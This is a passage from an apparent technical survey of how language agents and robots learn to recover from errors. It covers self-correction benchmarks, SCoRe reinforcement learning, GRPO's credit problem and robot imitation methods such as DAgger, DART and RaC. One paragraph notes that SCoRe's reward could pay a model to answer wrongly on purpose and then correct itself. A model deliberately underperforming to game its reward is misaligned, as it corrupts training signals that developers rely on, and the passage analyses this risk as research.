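Newer models do better, though still mainly on answers that are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, which is hard to do but easy to check by substituting the values into the conditions. Having the models review their answers removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

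On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer from wrong to right on 12.75% of the questions and from right to wrong on 13.25%. Only 35% of its first answers were right, so it lost more than a third of its correct answers. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with voting among several answers, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

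### A model's own errors and other people's

A model may leave a mistake alone because it can't tell that it is a mistake, or because it doesn't look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these explanations by showing a model the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the error, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the error is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. If $a_{\text{user}}$ and $a_{\text{own}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model ends with the right answer, the blind spot is

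$$1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}.$$

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in users' messages would correct only 28% of the same errors in its own replies.

Getting a model to correct itself was often easy. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases when its reply began with an error. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, this rose to 79.3%. With thinking turned on, it was 89.4%. Reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot.

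Tsui traces the difference to training data. In several common collections of instruction data, the typical example contains no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such phrases in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of those examples were mathematical, but the model improved on mathematical tests, so it seems to have learned a general habit of checking.

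However, these were planted errors, many of which the models would never have made. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest. An agent adopts a false premise because it looks right, so the premise is probably more like these natural mistakes than like "1 + 1 = 3".

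In a related test on reasoning problems, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and then asked the model to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the model's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, this raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B rejected none of the wrong calculations that appeared only in its own reasoning, but 87% of those that also appeared in its memory. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning hardly helped.

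Reasoning models again had less room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim in every version. Another reasoning model, gpt-oss-20B, rejected 77% of the claims in its own reasoning, and its improvements in the other versions were not statistically significant. Each setting had only 30 problems, all chosen because the model had earlier failed to reject the claim.

The models' final answers barely changed, because they often recomputed the right value without mentioning the wrong one. That is enough when the task is a sum, but an agent that silently works around a wrong claim leaves it in the record, where later steps can still use it. Reasoning also doesn't remove every form of self-favouritism. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate the same output as more correct when it is presented as their own, and that a larger reasoning budget doesn't reliably reduce this.

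### SCoRe and the habit of changing nothing

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on examples of correction can instead teach it not to change its answers at all. In their experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted a competition mathematics problem, was told that there might be an error, and tried again.

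| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong changed to right | Right changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same pairs, plus right answers paired with right ones | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
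| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues added pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to keep an answer. The model instead learned to keep every answer, which they call "behaviour collapse".

The other problem was distribution shift. As training on paired answers continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts that an earlier version of it had written, but worse at correcting its current first attempts. A coding test had a similar result. Paired training raised success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

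Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts avoids the shift, but the model can still collapse into repeating its first answer. It can earn full reward on the training problems either by improving its answer on the second attempt or by getting the first attempt right and repeating it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model drifted towards repetition. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow.

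SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, makes repetition less attractive in two stages. Stage I rewards only the second attempt, and penalizes the model if its first attempts move away from those of the original model. Let $x$ be the problem, $y_2$ the second answer and $r(y_2)$ its reward, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Stage I maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(y_2) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

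Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their first attempts are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Because the penalty keeps the first attempts about as bad as before, the model can increase its reward only by improving its second attempts.

Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second, equal to

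$$\alpha\,\big(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\big).$$

If $\alpha = 2$, a model that goes from wrong to right receives a total reward of 3. It receives 2 for being right twice, 0 for being wrong twice, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. These totals would reward the model for getting its first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it. This doesn't seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

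Both stages contributed. Accuracy rose from the first attempt to the second by 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without Stage I and 2.6 without the bonus. When Kumar and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning in Stage II with fine-tuning on successful corrections, the gain fell to 2.2 points, and both attempts were less accurate.

In mathematics, the model mostly learned to avoid spoiling right answers. Before training, its second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The share of wrong first attempts that the model fixed rose from about one in ten to one in seven. A version trained on programming improved more at fixing wrong answers, correcting 32% of its wrong first attempts compared with 17% before training.

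SCoRe trains a model to revise its answer once, after an instruction to look for an error. The model doesn't have to notice on its own that something is wrong halfway through a task, or undo any edits to files.

### Continuing from failed attempts

In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model to correct itself partway through its reasoning. They had the model attempt about 3,000 mathematics problems eight times each. They cut each failed attempt off halfway through, had the model write five new continuations from that point, and kept those that reached the right answer.

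Training then uses loss masking. The first half of the failed attempt, $y_{<t}$, stays in the context, but the model learns only to predict the tokens of the new continuation, $\tilde y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P_\theta\big(\tilde y_j \mid x,\, y_{<t},\, \tilde y_{<j}\big).$$

This way, the model practises what to do after a bad start without learning to produce one.

The control, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, used the same number of examples but took them from attempts that had succeeded from the beginning. The results below are for two model sizes on two of the mathematics tests.

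| Model and test | Before training | Trained on successful attempts | Reflective Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, Minerva | 37.6% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| 14 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| 14 billion parameters, Minerva | 43.8% | 47.4% | 50.7% |

Reflective Recovery did better on all the tests, but training on ordinary successful attempts alone produced more than half of the improvement in each of these rows. Reflective Recovery's 2.8-point advantage with the smaller model on AIME 2025 is less than one question on the 30-question exam. The control's score on the same exam changed by 5.3 points when the researchers increased its training data from 8,000 to 10,000 examples.

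It's also unclear how many of the examples show a recovery. Chen, Gao and colleagues didn't check whether the first half of each failed attempt contained the mistake, and by keeping only successful continuations they favoured first halves without it. Suppose that half of the failed attempts contain the mistake in their first half, and that a new continuation succeeds 10% of the time after the mistake and 40% of the time otherwise. Then 80% of the examples they keep would start without the mistake and teach no recovery from it.

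Cutting later, at three-quarters of the length, should capture more real errors. The later cut raised the smaller model's score on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 60.0%, but lowered it or left it unchanged on the other tests. The trained model wrote "I was wrong" more often than the control (88 times against 60 on one test), and "reconsider" more than twice as often. These phrases may be signs of self-correction, but a direct test would be to start both models from known mistakes and count how often each recovered.

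*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which software can check every step, so it is known where the mistakes are. Its method, Pyligent, first trains a model on correct solutions. The model then explores, and the checker marks the branches that fail. Each failed branch becomes a training example in which the model, at the point of failure, gives a command to go back to the last point from which the task was still solvable. When the trained model gives this command, the surrounding software deletes the failed branch from the context and can leave a short note about what went wrong.

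The clearest test is a maze of connected points in which the model is shown only the exits from its current point. A legal move may lead to a dead end several moves later. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained only on correct paths solved 3.8% of the mazes, while the same model trained with Pyligent solved 76.5%. The Pyligent-trained model also backtracked about four times as often, and 48% of its returns were to exactly the right point, compared with 23% for the model trained only on correct paths.

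On a small version of Sudoku, Pyligent raised success from 65% to 82%, and from 48% to 66% on the hardest puzzles. In Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, success rose from 29.4% to 50.4% in the detailed results, although the abstract reports a gain of only 13 points. Pyligent's training data also includes successful branches that were not in the control's data, so the failed branches may not explain all of the improvement.

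In Blocksworld, Pyligent's gains probably come mostly from choosing better moves in the first place, not from recovering after bad ones. It solved nearly 700 tasks that the control did not, but going back helped in only a little over 11% of them. On Sudoku, training three times as long on the failed branches improved the model's choice of where to return. But the model must also choose the right next step, and it usually solved fewer puzzles after the longer training.

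In the maze, the model can easily notice a mistake because it can see that it has reached a dead end. It learns to trace the failure to an earlier choice and drop everything after that. The software then cleans up the record, and nothing outside the record needs repair. A coding agent trained this way would still have to realize that `radsimp.py` is a dead end, and it would need its edits reverted along with its text.

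### Why a reward for success can miss recovery

Pyligent's training data spells out the recovery action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has to find that action by chance before training can reward it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

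$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, $\bar r$ is 0.125 and $\sigma$ is about 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38, so the model learns mainly from its one success. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but software usually adds a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

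Suppose the SymPy agent has already edited `radsimp.py` and has a 1% chance of leaving that file for the right one. The chance that at least one of eight attempts does so is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077,$$

or about 8%. The other 92% of groups contain no example of leaving. The agent also has to finish the fix to earn the reward. If it manages this in 30% of the attempts in which it leaves, only 2.4% of groups contain a rewarded recovery. Larger groups help, but they are expensive when each attempt means running a coding agent for dozens of steps. Even with 64 attempts, the chance that any of them leaves the file is only 47%.

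This is slow but possible, since the agent would leave the file at least once in about 77 of 1,000 groups of eight. If the chance were one in 100,000 instead of one in 100, it would probably not do so in any of the 1,000 groups. The agent would then need to get the action from another source, such as a teacher.

Training usually starts each attempt at the beginning of the task, which gives recovery even less weight. Suppose the agent opens the right file first half the time and always succeeds from there, but recovers from opening the wrong file only 1% of the time. About 99% of its successes then involve no recovery. Training will mostly improve its first choice, so it will open the wrong file less often and get less practice at recovering. Kumar and colleagues saw much the same thing when their model learned to get the first attempt right and repeat it.

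When a recovery does earn a reward, basic GRPO gives every action in the attempt the same advantage. This makes the wrong edit to `radsimp.py` more likely, along with the decision to undo it. Comparison with the other attempts should eventually correct this if attempts without the wrong edit succeed more often.

### Reinforcement learning has taught models to backtrack

Despite these obstacles, models trained with reinforcement learning do revise their own reasoning. Tsui points to the many correction phrases in their output and argues that rewarding only the final answer lets a model make an error and then fix it. When its reply began with a planted error, DeepSeek-R1 still reached the right answer 90.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% for DeepSeek-V3, the corresponding model without reasoning training. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on also resist self-conditioning.

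These comparisons don't isolate reinforcement learning, because developers also fine-tune such models on written reasoning. Fine-tuning alone can teach self-correction. Two Llama models trained on 600,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had blind spots 84% smaller on average than the models they were compared with. DeepSeek-V3 reached 90.2% when Tsui added "Wait", so it already had most of the ability to correct these errors. Reinforcement learning seems to have made an existing behaviour more common, which is easier than discovering a new one.

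Long reasoning also gives that behaviour many more chances to appear. If a model has a 0.1% chance of reconsidering at the start of each sentence, it will reconsider at least once in 39% of attempts at a 500-sentence mathematical solution. An agent with the same chance at each of 20 steps will do so in only 2% of attempts. Modern agents get more chances because they reason at length between actions, but they have to reconsider while the evidence against the premise is in view. They must also act on the thought and often repair what they have already done, whereas a wrong line in a mathematical solution can be left in place.

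Some training methods raise the chance of success by having the model make more attempts at problems it has already failed. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) trains a model to find details in images. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model continues from a failed attempt, which worked better than making more attempts from scratch. Leaving the failed attempts out of the main training objective lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 67.8%.

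*FC-SWE* (2026) does something similar for coding agents. The agent makes eight independent attempts at a software issue. For each one that fails, it makes another attempt, starting with the failed patch and the output of the checking software. This method guarantees practice after failure, but it also tells the agent that it has failed. In ordinary use, an agent that believes its patch is correct gets no such message.

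How much practice this yields depends on the task. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports at least one successful alternative branch to learn from after 42.7% of failed main attempts in mathematics, 14% to 21% in ALFWorld's household tasks, and only 5.0% in WebShop, a simulated shop.

### Diagnosing a stalled run

An agent can also get help while it works, without any change to the model. *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* (Kadu and Krishnan, ICML 2026) describes such a system. Every three steps, a fast process slightly refines what the agent is doing. The system also scores the agent's progress, and after five low scores in a row, a slow process looks for the cause. It records what triggered the failure, a diagnosis, and a fix it has verified.

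On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the system raised success from 35.1% to 75.4% with Qwen3-8B and from 46.3% to 88.1% with GPT-5. Much of this gain came from using more computation on each task. With Qwen3-8B, the system scored only 2.7 points higher than a tree-search method given the same amount of computation, and 6.7 points higher than Self-Refine, in which the model critiques and revises its own output.

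Such a system could complement training, because it makes the agent reconsider in situations where it might otherwise do so only 1% of the time. The recorded diagnoses and fixes could also serve as training examples for states where ordinary sampling finds no recovery. But the slow process starts only when progress looks poor, so it probably wouldn't have started for the agent that built a website in the wrong directory, which would have seemed to be making steady progress.

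## How have robots been taught to recover?

Engineers met this problem in robots long before language agents existed. In *DART* (2017), Laskey, Lee and colleagues describe an early self-driving car, trained to imitate human drivers, that would steer towards the edge of the road and fail to get back. Roboticists have since found several ways to collect examples of recovery, and some of their experiments show how much those examples help beyond the benefit of having more data.

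### What to record when a car drifts

Suppose a student policy lets a car drift half a metre to the left of its lane. Ordinary demonstrations are little help, because the expert stayed near the centre. Four methods address this problem.

| Method | Who is driving when the car drifts | What goes into the training data |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The student, all or part of the time | How the expert would steer from each position the car reaches |
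| HG-DAgger | The student, until the expert takes the wheel | The expert's drive back to the lane |
| DART | The expert, while software disturbs the steering | The steering the expert intended, without the disturbance |
| RaC | The student, until the expert takes over | A return to an earlier, familiar position, then a new attempt |

DAgger is most demanding for a human expert. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by feeling how the car responds. If the car doesn't respond to their steering, or responds only some of the time, they start to overcorrect and their labels get worse. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) therefore gives the expert full control from when they take over until they hand the car back.

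Kelly and colleagues compared the methods in simulation on a two-lane road where the student had to weave between cars parked about every 30 metres. Each policy started with 10,000 examples of expert driving and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Under DAgger, the car followed the expert's commands 85% of the time in the first round but only about 44% in the fifth, and learning became unstable in the later rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, as measured by collisions and departures from the road, though this comparison used only eight layouts of parked cars.

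However, somebody has to watch the student the whole time and recognize trouble early. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit tasks where a person can't quickly identify and react to an unsafe situation.

DART avoids letting an unreliable student drive at all. Software adds random disturbances to the expert's controls, so the expert has to keep correcting the car and the recording fills up with corrections. The disturbances should resemble the student's own errors. DART trains a student on the demonstrations so far, compares its action $\hat u_t$ with the expert's action $u^\star_t$ in the same states, and gives the noise the covariance

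$$\Sigma \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}(\hat u_t-u^\star_t)(\hat u_t-u^\star_t)^{\top}\Big].$$

If the student steers badly but brakes well, most of the noise goes into the steering. The overall size of the noise depends on a guess about how large the trained student's errors will be.

On a simulated walking humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by 5% during data collection, while the students that DAgger put in control earned 80% less than the expert. Laskey and colleagues also had four people train a real robot to reach for objects in clutter, where DART did 62% better on average than behaviour cloning. They assume that the noise doesn't change how the expert acts, which may not hold for people. Under their analysis, the noise also doesn't help a student that can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

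### Why noise and chunking can stop errors from growing

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a student with continuous actions can make errors that grow exponentially, even when it imitates the expert closely. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) showed that the two practices in its title, both common in robotics, can prevent this.

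One method is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. This can help in a system that settles down when left alone, because the policy's reactions can make its errors grow. The apparent risk is that the robot can't react to anything while it carries out the actions.

Suppose a disturbance shrinks by 10% per step on its own, and each time the student looks and reacts, it also multiplies the disturbance by 1.5. A student that reacts at every step multiplies the disturbance by $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$ per step, making it more than three million times as large after 50 steps. A student that reacts only every fifth step multiplies it by $0.9^5 \times 1.5 \approx 0.89$ every five steps, so about 30% of it remains after 50 steps.

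Let $E_{\text{demo}}$ be the student's squared error on the demonstrations and $E_{\text{run}}$ the squared gap between its own run and the expert's. For long enough chunks, Zhang and colleagues proved that

$$E_{\text{run}} \;\lesssim\; E_{\text{demo}},$$

ignoring constants that don't depend on the length of the task. The chunks needn't be very long, but the robot must carry them out. Predicting several actions and then using only the first doesn't help.

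The result depends on the system being stable without feedback. Many robot arms meet this condition because a low-level controller holds the gripper at whatever position the policy outputs. A simulated running robot without such a controller did far worse with chunking.

For systems that are unstable when left alone, Zhang and colleagues turned to noise. Their version is simpler than DART, with random noise of a fixed size $\sigma$ in some of the demonstrations and none in the rest. With an equal mix of the two, and provided that the system and the policies are smooth and the expert can keep the system stable,

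$$E_{\text{run}} \;\lesssim\; \frac{H}{\sigma^2}\,E_{\text{demo}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. The error can still grow with the length of the task, but no longer exponentially.

Adding noise to the expert's actions works because the student's errors also affect the robot only through its actions. The noise pushes the robot furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the expert gives the most corrections where the student most needs them. The recording has to contain the actions the expert intended, because performance collapsed when Zhang and colleagues trained on the noisy actions instead. With the intended actions, training on one round of noisy demonstrations matched DAgger and DART on a simulated running robot, though the expert never saw the student's attempts.

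### Is that why chunking works in practice?

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, proposed a different reason for chunking's success. Human demonstrators remember what they have been doing, while most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. If a demonstrator pauses before grasping a table leg, two frames don't show how long the pause has lasted, so a policy trained on the demonstration may hover there indefinitely. Chunking carries the policy past the pause by committing it to several actions at a time.

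One study tested how often a robot should look again as it acts, using a simulated task in which the robot screws a leg into a table top. One scripted expert chose its actions using only the current and previous frames. A second expert also followed hidden plans, paused for up to 16 steps and repeated alignment movements. Robots trained to imitate the first expert did best when they looked again after every action, while those trained on the second did best when they carried out several actions before looking again. Three other tasks showed the same difference between robots trained on experts without memory and robots trained on human demonstrations.

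If chunking mainly limited compounding errors, it should become less useful once another method reduces those errors. Zeng and colleagues tried two such methods on the table task: adding demonstrations and training on corrections. With 100 demonstrations, even students of the memoryless expert did best with chunks of four actions, so compounding errors did matter when data were scarce. That advantage disappeared with 200 demonstrations, and increasing them to 1,000 changed little. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections each, also had little effect on the best chunk length. The corrections taught the robot to fix missed insertions but didn't stop it from endlessly realigning the leg.

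Giving the student a longer memory removed the need for chunking. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden plans, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and committed to fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best policy that saw two frames. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best two-frame policy succeeded in 75% of 20 trials and the best eight-frame policy in 90%, but twelve frames did no better than two.

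These experiments do not contradict the theorem. Zhang and colleagues' own chunking tests used 50 or 100 demonstrations, and Zeng and colleagues also found that compounding errors mattered with that amount of data. With more data, the student's poor memory seems to be the larger problem, although the direct comparison of the two explanations covers only one task.

Longer memory doesn't always help. It led Swamy and colleagues' running robots to repeat their own past actions. But the table-leg robot needed history to infer what the expert was doing, and had enough demonstrations to learn how to use that history.

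### Going back before trying again

In HG-DAgger, the expert usually moves the task forward from wherever the student got stuck. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead has the operator step in when failure looks likely, return the robot to a state like those earlier in the demonstrations, and then complete the current part of the task. The episode ends there, so the data contain no later stages that start from states reached by a mixture of human and robot actions.

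Going back undoes progress, so an expert would normally avoid it, but it is often easier to learn than the task itself. A robot could start hanging a shirt that lies in any of many positions on the table, but the collar has to go onto the hanger in one particular way.

Suppose the robot gets the collar on in half of its attempts and keeps trying for as long as it can. If it can return to a good starting position after 90% of its failures, it eventually succeeds 91% of the time. If it can return after only 20%, it eventually succeeds 56% of the time. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever went wrong before.

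Recovery is rare in ordinary robot data. Hu and colleagues found it in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large collection of demonstrations. They tested RaC on hanging shirts, sealing airtight lids, packing takeaway boxes and a simulated assembly task. It reached higher success rates than training on full demonstrations or HG-DAgger-style corrections, improved faster as data grew, and needed as little as a tenth of the data. Earlier systems trained on more than 5,000 demonstrations hung a shirt successfully about 75% of the time. The success rate of RaC's policies rose roughly in line with the number of recovery movements they made.

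### Recovery data or just more data?

RaC compared the methods as their data grew, so the advantage came from the type of data and not the amount. Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) made a similar comparison in *RECALL* for a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They let the model attempt ten simulated tasks and used a separate predictor to mark where the model was uncertain enough to need help. They then reset the simulator to the first such point in a run, and an expert completed the task from there. The control was an equally large set of demonstrations of the same tasks, each starting from the beginning.

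| Training data | Success over 500 test runs |
|---|---|
| Original data only | 59.8% |
| Original data plus demonstrations from the beginning | 60.2% |
| Original data plus demonstrations from the first uncertain point | 72.4% |

Adding more ordinary demonstrations helped very little, so the benefit of the other new demonstrations came from where they started. Some of that gain may come from practising the hard parts of each task rather than from learning to recover, because a model can be uncertain at a difficult step without having made a mistake. The advantage was smaller when Karli and Fitzgerald scaled the inputs and actions using statistics from the old data instead of recalculating those statistics.

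Using demonstrations from every uncertain point gave 68.4% success, no better than using those from the first point alone. Training on only the new demonstrations reduced success to 28.4% overall and to 0.4% on the five tasks they covered. Keeping the old data in the training set prevented this drop.

A model can also be uncertain in states from which it could never recover, so practising there is useless. In *Beyond Conservatism*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore train a separate policy to explore unfamiliar states from which the main policy would probably return to expert-like behaviour. Their method depends on the main policy's own ability to return, whereas the recoverability parameter in DAgger's bound assumes that the expert takes over.

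Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Replan for Error Recovery*, used reinforcement learning instead of more demonstrations. Their simulator, ERR-Env, saves the complete scene after a deliberate error, so a model can practise from exactly that state. The model has 2 billion parameters and chooses among high-level actions, such as picking up an object or moving the arm out of the way. It first learned from 65,000 examples drawn from about 20,000 episodes, including recoveries. During reinforcement learning, software that knows where each object belongs scored every state as

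$$q(s) = \text{progress}(s) - \text{penalty}(s),$$

and rewarded each pick or place mainly by how much it changed $q$. Putting a toy on the wrong plate therefore costs reward, and removing it earns reward. The model never sees these scores.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of errors that the model corrected from 42.5% to 65.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model without this training, corrected 49.1%. When Wang and colleagues left recovery data out of the reinforcement learning, the model corrected 39.1% of errors, although its overall task success rose from 19.0% to 25.0%. More practice in general is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement in recovery.

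The gain varied widely by type of error. When the arm blocked the camera, the correction rate rose from 40.7% to 89.2%, which accounts for about 70% of the overall gain. The remedy is always the same single action, moving the arm home. For misplaced objects, where the model has to work out what is wrong, the rate rose only from 27.0% to 40.1%. Correcting the error often wasn't enough, as the trained model went on to finish the task without further errors in only 22.2% of cases, up from 8.6%.

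Rewarding individual actions was important. When trained with a standard method that gives every action in a run the same credit, the model corrected 49.7% of errors and finished cleanly after an error less often than it had before reinforcement learning.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng et al., 2026) trains one policy for the task and another for fixing the scene after a failure. A coding agent builds a simulated copy of the workstation, where it can cause failures and develop recoveries without damaging anything. On the real robots, a vision-language model monitors for failures, selects a recovery such as "push the stuck ring down" and checks that it worked. If no recovery applies, a person demonstrates one, and the demonstration becomes training data.

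Liu and colleagues tested Recova on packing a pencil box, stacking rings, and drawing and discarding a mahjong tile, with 20 trials per task. The initial policy succeeded in 23.8% of trials. Further training on successful runs and human demonstrations, collected as in DAgger, raised this to 77.5%, and switching on the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. On the tile-drawing task, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth.

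None of the three versions received an equal number of extra ordinary demonstrations instead, so part of the rise to 77.5% could come from having more data of any kind. The last ten points are eight more successes in 80 trials. They come from using recovery skills, but a robot that recovers also gets another attempt at the task.

### How language agents differ from robots

| | Robot | Language agent |
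|---|---|---|
| Who can act as expert | Often anyone who can operate the controls | A person or stronger model able to spot the false premise |
| Resetting a mistaken state | Exact in simulation, slow by hand | Easy for files in a sandbox, impossible for payments and sent messages |
| Is the error visible? | Usually, on camera | Often not, if the action returns a success message |
| Where the error lies | Mostly in the position of the robot or an object | Often in what the agent believes, as well as in its files |

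Language agents are easier to reset than robots. Recova needed a simulated workstation because people would otherwise have had to rearrange the objects after each failure. With a coding agent, a developer can copy its files and record just after a wrong edit and start hundreds of attempts from that point. This allows the kind of practice ERR-Env provides and makes recovery easy to measure.

Finding an expert is harder. A person watching a robot can see a cup tip over, but a person watching the SymPy agent sees sensible-looking edits to the file named in the error report. Kelly and colleagues' warning applies to this person, who can't quickly tell that anything is wrong. If the developers already have the correct patch, they can give it to the expert, who will then know when to step in. But as in the two-file example, the student also needs to have seen some evidence against its premise, such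 as the repeated test failure.

RECALL's predictor requests help when the model is uncertain, which might avoid this problem if the request comes early enough. If an agent's uncertainty fades as quickly after a false claim as it did in Chakrabarti's long answers, the request would have to come as the agent adopts the premise. RECALL found that the first uncertain point is enough, which is encouraging, but its robots were making movement errors.

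Going back before trying again should also suit coding agents, because reverting a file is much easier than finding a bug. But a robot's second grasp will differ a little from its first, while a coding agent that reverts its edits but keeps its false premise will probably make another useless edit to the same file. The calculation for the shirt-hanging robot then no longer holds, because the attempts all fail for the same reason. A demonstration for a coding agent therefore has to show it abandoning the premise as well as reverting the edits.

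This difference comes partly from memory. Once a car with two frames of history is back in its lane, nothing in its input shows that it left, while the SymPy agent's old reasoning stays in its record. Robots may lose this advantage as developers give them longer histories. Robots controlled by language models can already act on false premises, as in *LEAF*.

Chunking is unlikely to help a language agent recover from a false premise. It works when disturbances fade by themselves, but a wrong edit stays in the file until somebody removes it. Making five edits before reading the test results would only delay the evidence that the premise is wrong.

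Random noise wouldn't work well for terminal agents either. Random changes to an expert's commands would mostly produce typos and invalid arguments, which the terminal reports and agents already fix fairly well. DART's underlying idea, that the disturbances should match the student's own errors, is more useful. For the SymPy agent, that would mean starting the expert with a plausible but useless edit already in `radsimp.py` and the reasoning that led to it in the record.

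## Does it help to have an expert act in the agent's own mistaken states?

A student model makes plenty of wrong edits on its own, so developers of coding agents don't have to invent plausible ones. They can let the student work until it has gone wrong and then have a stronger model take over. Students trained this way finish more tasks than students trained only on an expert's runs, but it is less clear that they have become better at recovering.

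### How far a coding agent drifts from its expert

Lauffer and colleagues measured how different the student's runs become from the expert's. Their two students had already learned from trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert. They collected 50 runs from each model on ten software problems and used an embedding model to turn the history at each step into 4,096 numbers representing its content. They then fitted a normal distribution to each model's numbers and computed the Fréchet distance between student and expert, whose square is

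$$d^2 = \lVert m_S - m_E \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C_S + C_E - 2\,(C_S C_E)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $m_S$ and $m_E$ are the average histories of the student and the expert, and $C_S$ and $C_E$ describe how the histories vary around those averages.

The distance dipped until about step 10, rose sharply until step 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Different samples of the expert's runs stayed close to one another throughout. So even after imitation training, the student was reaching situations that the expert's runs didn't cover. But the student's histories weren't necessarily worse, because the distance also reflects differences in wording and in the order in which the models read files.

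### Handing the run to a stronger model

To train the student in these situations, Lauffer and colleagues use what they call on-policy expert corrections.

1. The student starts the task and works until a randomly chosen step between 0 and 30.
2. The expert takes over with the same files and the full history, converted to its own format. Nothing tells it that another model took the earlier steps.
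3. The expert finishes the task. The researchers keep the run only if the final patch passes all the tests.
4. The student trains only on the expert's steps, with loss masking applied to its own.

DAgger doesn't test whether the expert's advice would have worked. If the expert instead finishes the task, the tests can check its advice. But only the expert's first step directly follows the student's work, and each later state depends more on the expert. This approach also loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee.

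The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which had already trained on 2,000 expert runs. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects.

| Further training | Issues fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |

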